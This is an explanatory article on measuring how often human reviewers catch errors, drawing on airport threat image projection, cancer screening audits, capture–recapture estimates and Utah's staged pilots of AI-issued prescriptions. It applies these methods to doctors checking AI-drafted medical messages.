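Airports have long planted faults through threat image projection. While an officer screens real luggage, software adds the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. An officer who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the item was projected. If it was, the officer has to examine the bag again without the projected image, because the passenger might be carrying a real threat. EU rules require extra training for officers whose catch rate on projected items falls below a threshold.

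In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these projected threats, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many an officer must see before the officer's score is reliable. Reliability here is the share of the variation between officers' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance.

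About 100 projected threats gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups of officers. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect one person, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 214 threats on average. At this airport's seeding rate of 2.9%, an officer would have to screen about 7,400 bags to see that many.

A clinic would face the same problem. If a doctor reviews 50 drafts a day and 3% of them contain seeded errors, he will take more than three months to see 100 drafts with seeded errors. If he catches 12 of the first 20, his true catch rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. If he catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%. The clinic could pool the results of all its doctors to learn much sooner whether its review works as a whole.

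Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The odds of catching the real item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in an officer's score on projected threats. An earlier study had found a moderate correlation between the two measures in one data set and none in another.

The scores were more useful for ranking officers than for predicting how many real threats they would catch. Officers caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the projected threats. One reason may be that projected threats can look artificial. In other research, officers judged about a third of such images unrealistic. Scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because the officers improved or because they came to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of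 its images each year, but the data can't separate the two explanations.

The airport's system also recorded no usable false rejection rate. It counted all the bags officers stopped, but many of those contained oversized liquids or laptops that passengers should have taken out. An officer who stopped more bags would have scored better. Some systems avoid this by showing complete, prepared images of both dangerous and harmless bags.

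### Tests on known cases

Britain's National Health Service breast screening programme tests its mammogram readers separately from their ordinary work. All readers must take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, in which each test has 60 examinations with normal, benign and abnormal findings, according to AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases*. Because the set includes healthy women, it measures false recalls as well as missed cancers. The programme considers the results along with each reader's record in real screening.

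The test predicts real performance only loosely. Among 536 English readers, the correlation between the cancers they missed in the test and those they missed in practice was 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Among 41 Australian radiologists who took a similar test, the correlation between the share of cancers they found in it and their detection rate for invasive cancers at work was about 0.5.

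Part of the weakness probably comes from the records of real work. Even a busy reader sees only a few dozen cancers a year, so chance has a large effect on how many they miss. The English figure also includes only the missed cancers that a second reader caught, which leaves out any that both readers tend to overlook.

People behave differently in a test. A group of American radiologists missed far fewer cancers in a laboratory session than in their ordinary work. A test on known cases therefore measures what reviewers can recognise when they are paying attention. To measure what they catch on a normal day, an organisation can seed errors into their ordinary work.

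A clinic could compare what its doctors catch in a test with what they approve in their inbox to find out why errors get through. If the doctors miss the ibuprofen error in both, they need to learn about the interaction or see the medication list. If they catch it in the test but approve it in their inbox, more teaching is unlikely to help, and the clinic should look at their workload or at how the drafts appear on the screen.

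### Making seeded errors for AI drafts

Planted errors give a useful catch rate only if they resemble the errors the AI makes. If a clinic plants misspelled drug names but the AI's real mistakes are fluent replies that overlook a symptom, the doctors could catch 90% of the planted errors and still miss most of the real ones.

The AI's past mistakes are the obvious source of realistic errors to plant, but a clinic that collects only the mistakes its doctors corrected will end up with the ones doctors find easy to catch. It also needs errors that were discovered in other ways, such as through complaints, hospital admissions or a second review. The collection will go out of date too, since a new version of the AI may make different mistakes.

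The clinic must also make sure that no seeded error reaches a patient. A false sentence in a draft is more dangerous than a fake bomb projected into an airport's image of a suitcase, because the doctor's approval would normally send the draft to the patient. The software has to block a seeded draft whatever the doctor decides, tell him what he missed, and then give him the original to review. He still has to read the original carefully, because the AI may have made a mistake of its own.

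With seeding, an officer may assume that a bag contains no threat at all once the system indicates that it contains no projected threat. Buser and colleagues warn of this mistake, and it is part of the reason they recommend keeping covert tests with real items.

Seeding also changes what it measures. If 0.5% of the AI's drafts are faulty and the clinic adds errors to another 3%, the doctor will see a faulty draft about once in 29 instead of once in 200. That may keep him more alert, which is one reason airports use seeding, but his catch rate may fall again if the clinic stops.

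### Checking a sample a second time

A laboratory that examines cervical smears has a problem similar to the clinic's. A smear contains tens of thousands of cells, and the person at the microscope has to find the few abnormal ones. If they find none, the laboratory reports the smear as negative and nobody normally looks at it again.

US federal rules therefore require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the smears that the first screener passed as negative. The laboratory chooses some at random and others from women at high risk, and must finish the check before it reports those results. When a woman turns out to have a serious abnormality, the laboratory must also re-examine any of her negative smears it holds from the previous five years.

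Most of the smears a second screener sees are normal. Suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 smears, of which 500 are abnormal, and the first screener finds 450. The remaining 50 are among the 9,550 smears passed as negative. A random 10% sample of those contains about five abnormal smears, and a second screener who catches 80% will find four, leaving 46 women with the wrong result.

The sample is more useful for measuring the first screener's catch rate. Four errors in a tenth of the negatives suggest about 40 in all, so the estimated catch rate is 450 out of 490, or 92%. The true rate is 90%, and the estimate is too high because the second screener also missed some errors. The estimate is also imprecise, because with only four errors found, chance alone means the catch rate could be anywhere from about 82% to 98%.

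British laboratories instead adopted rapid review, in which someone looks at every negative smear for about a minute. This misses more than a full examination would, but it covers every woman. In this example, rapid review would have to find only five of the 50 missed abnormalities to protect more women than the 10% sample.

A clinic could have a second doctor re-examine some approved drafts, with enough time and the full medical record. It should include some rejected drafts to measure the false rejection rate, and hide the first doctor's decisions so they don't influence the second doctor.

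If the clinic checks a sample of replies after sending them, the check can't protect the patients who received them. The EDPS makes this objection to sampling, and adds that a small sample may miss errors that mainly affect one group of people. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

Sampling riskier drafts more heavily finds more errors, but the clinic then has to weight the results. Suppose 5% of approved drafts mention a blood thinner, and the clinic samples 50 of those and 50 of the rest. If four of the blood-thinner drafts (8%) and one of the others (2%) are faulty, the sample has an error rate of 5%. The estimate for all approved drafts is only 2.3%, which is 5% of 8% plus 95% of 2%.

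### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two reviewers who check the same work independently can estimate how many faults both of them missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist catches, marks and releases some fish, then checks what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two developers review the same large program without conferring. The first finds 30 faults, the second finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The second developer found 18 of the first one's 30, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. If 24 faults are 60% of the total, the total is 40. In general, with n₁ faults found by the first reviewer, n₂ by the second and m by both:

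estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the developers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different faults, so about four remain. With counts this small, the true total could be as high as 45 through chance alone.

The calculation assumes that the second developer is just as likely to find a fault the first developer missed as one the first developer found. If both tend to miss the same faults, this assumption fails and the estimate is too low. Suppose the program also contained 20 faults that neither developer could recognise. They would still find 30 and 24 faults, with 18 in common. The estimate would still be four remaining faults, but the true number would be 24.

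The error can be large even if every fault has some chance of being found. Of 100 faults, for example, 50 might be easy to find and 50 hard. Two developers who each catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones would find 50 each, with about 41 in common (40.5 easy and 0.5 hard). The formula estimates the total as 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Together the developers have found 59, so they would conclude that two remain when there are 41.

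More generally, let d₁ and d₂ be the two reviewers' catch rates and c their covariance, which is positive when the reviewers tend to miss the same faults. Out of N faults, both reviewers will catch about N(d₁d₂ + c), so the estimate of N is roughly N × d₁d₂ / (d₁d₂ + c), which is too low whenever c is positive.

The Dutch screening series suggests how far off the method could be. First readers found 616 cancers, and blinded second readers found another 82. If the second readers were equally good and also found 616 in all, both readers found 534 of the cancers. The formula then estimates a total of 711, which is 13 more than the readers found between them. Another 168 cancers appeared before the next screen. No comparison of readers could have revealed those that were not yet visible, but both readers probably missed some of the others because they tend to overlook the same kinds of cancer.

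The estimate can also be low because the reviewers talked to each other, which increases the overlap between the faults they find. It will be too high if they divide the work, such as when one looks mainly for security flaws and the other for wrong medical advice. Reviewers of an AI system's work are likely to share blind spots, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum. If two reviewers have little overlap, many faults probably remain, but a large overlap doesn't prove that few do.

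### Loosening review in stages

An organisation can also begin by checking everything and relax the review as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this in a one-year pilot that began in autumn 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes topical acne medicines to adults based on facial images and a questionnaire. The system can choose only from pre-approved treatments and does not handle severe acne.

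ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. In the third stage, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The company's own description, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), differs in some details. Two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage, reviews in the second stage happen at least weekly, and the final sample is 10% a month. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

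Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions. If the AI's true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance of 100 correct prescriptions in a row is (1−p)¹⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is 2.95%, so an error rate above about 3% would be unlikely to produce such a record. Three divided by the number of error-free cases approximates this upper 95% bound on the error rate, giving 0.6% for 500 cases.

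But the physicians can only report the errors they catch. If their catch rate is d, a prescription contains an error that they would find with probability p × d, and the 3% bound applies to that product. The bound on the AI's error rate is therefore 3% divided by d:

| Physicians' catch rate | Highest plausible AI error rate after 100 cases with no error found |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 60% | 5% |
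| 30% | 10% |
| 0% | No limit |

The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages in the earlier simulation caught about a third of the serious errors. If Utah's physicians did no better, they could find no errors in the first stage even with an AI that is wrong nearly one time in ten.

Another weakness of the 95% agreement target is that careless physicians make it easier to meet. A physician who approves everything agrees with the AI 100% of the time. If the AI were wrong in 10% of cases and the physicians caught 30% of its errors and rejected 1% of its sound prescriptions, they would agree with it 96% of the time. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier use. That figure alone can't establish that the system is right that often, though it may well be. The company's chief medical advisor is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot.

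Utah applies similar rules to AI systems that renew existing prescriptions. One company, Legion, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000 before it moves to monthly random samples, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the Doctronic AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months. That is lower than Nolla's figure, but Doctronic's physicians may have checked more carefully.

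According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic analyses the cases where its AI and the physicians disagreed, and after about three months it had rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". As with the overnight scan reports in Nottingham, studying disagreements can't find errors that both sides missed. The state has since begun its own review of the pilot, which could find such errors if it re-examines cases where the AI and the physicians agreed.

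The state could do the same for the acne pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets Nolla share de-identified patient data with outside auditors for statistical validation. Utah could also plant errors in the first stage and use software to stop them from reaching a pharmacy. If the physicians caught 18 of 20 realistic planted errors, their catch rate would probably be above 70%. Finding no errors in the 100 real prescriptions would then suggest that the AI's error rate is below roughly 4%.

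By the third stage, a change in the AI could be hard to notice. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would contain 100 of them. If an update tripled the error rate from 1% to 3%, the expected number of errors in the sample would rise from one to three, but in about one month in five the sample would still contain one error or none. The first 100 approvals couldn't reveal the change either, because they apply only to the version of the system that wrote those prescriptions.
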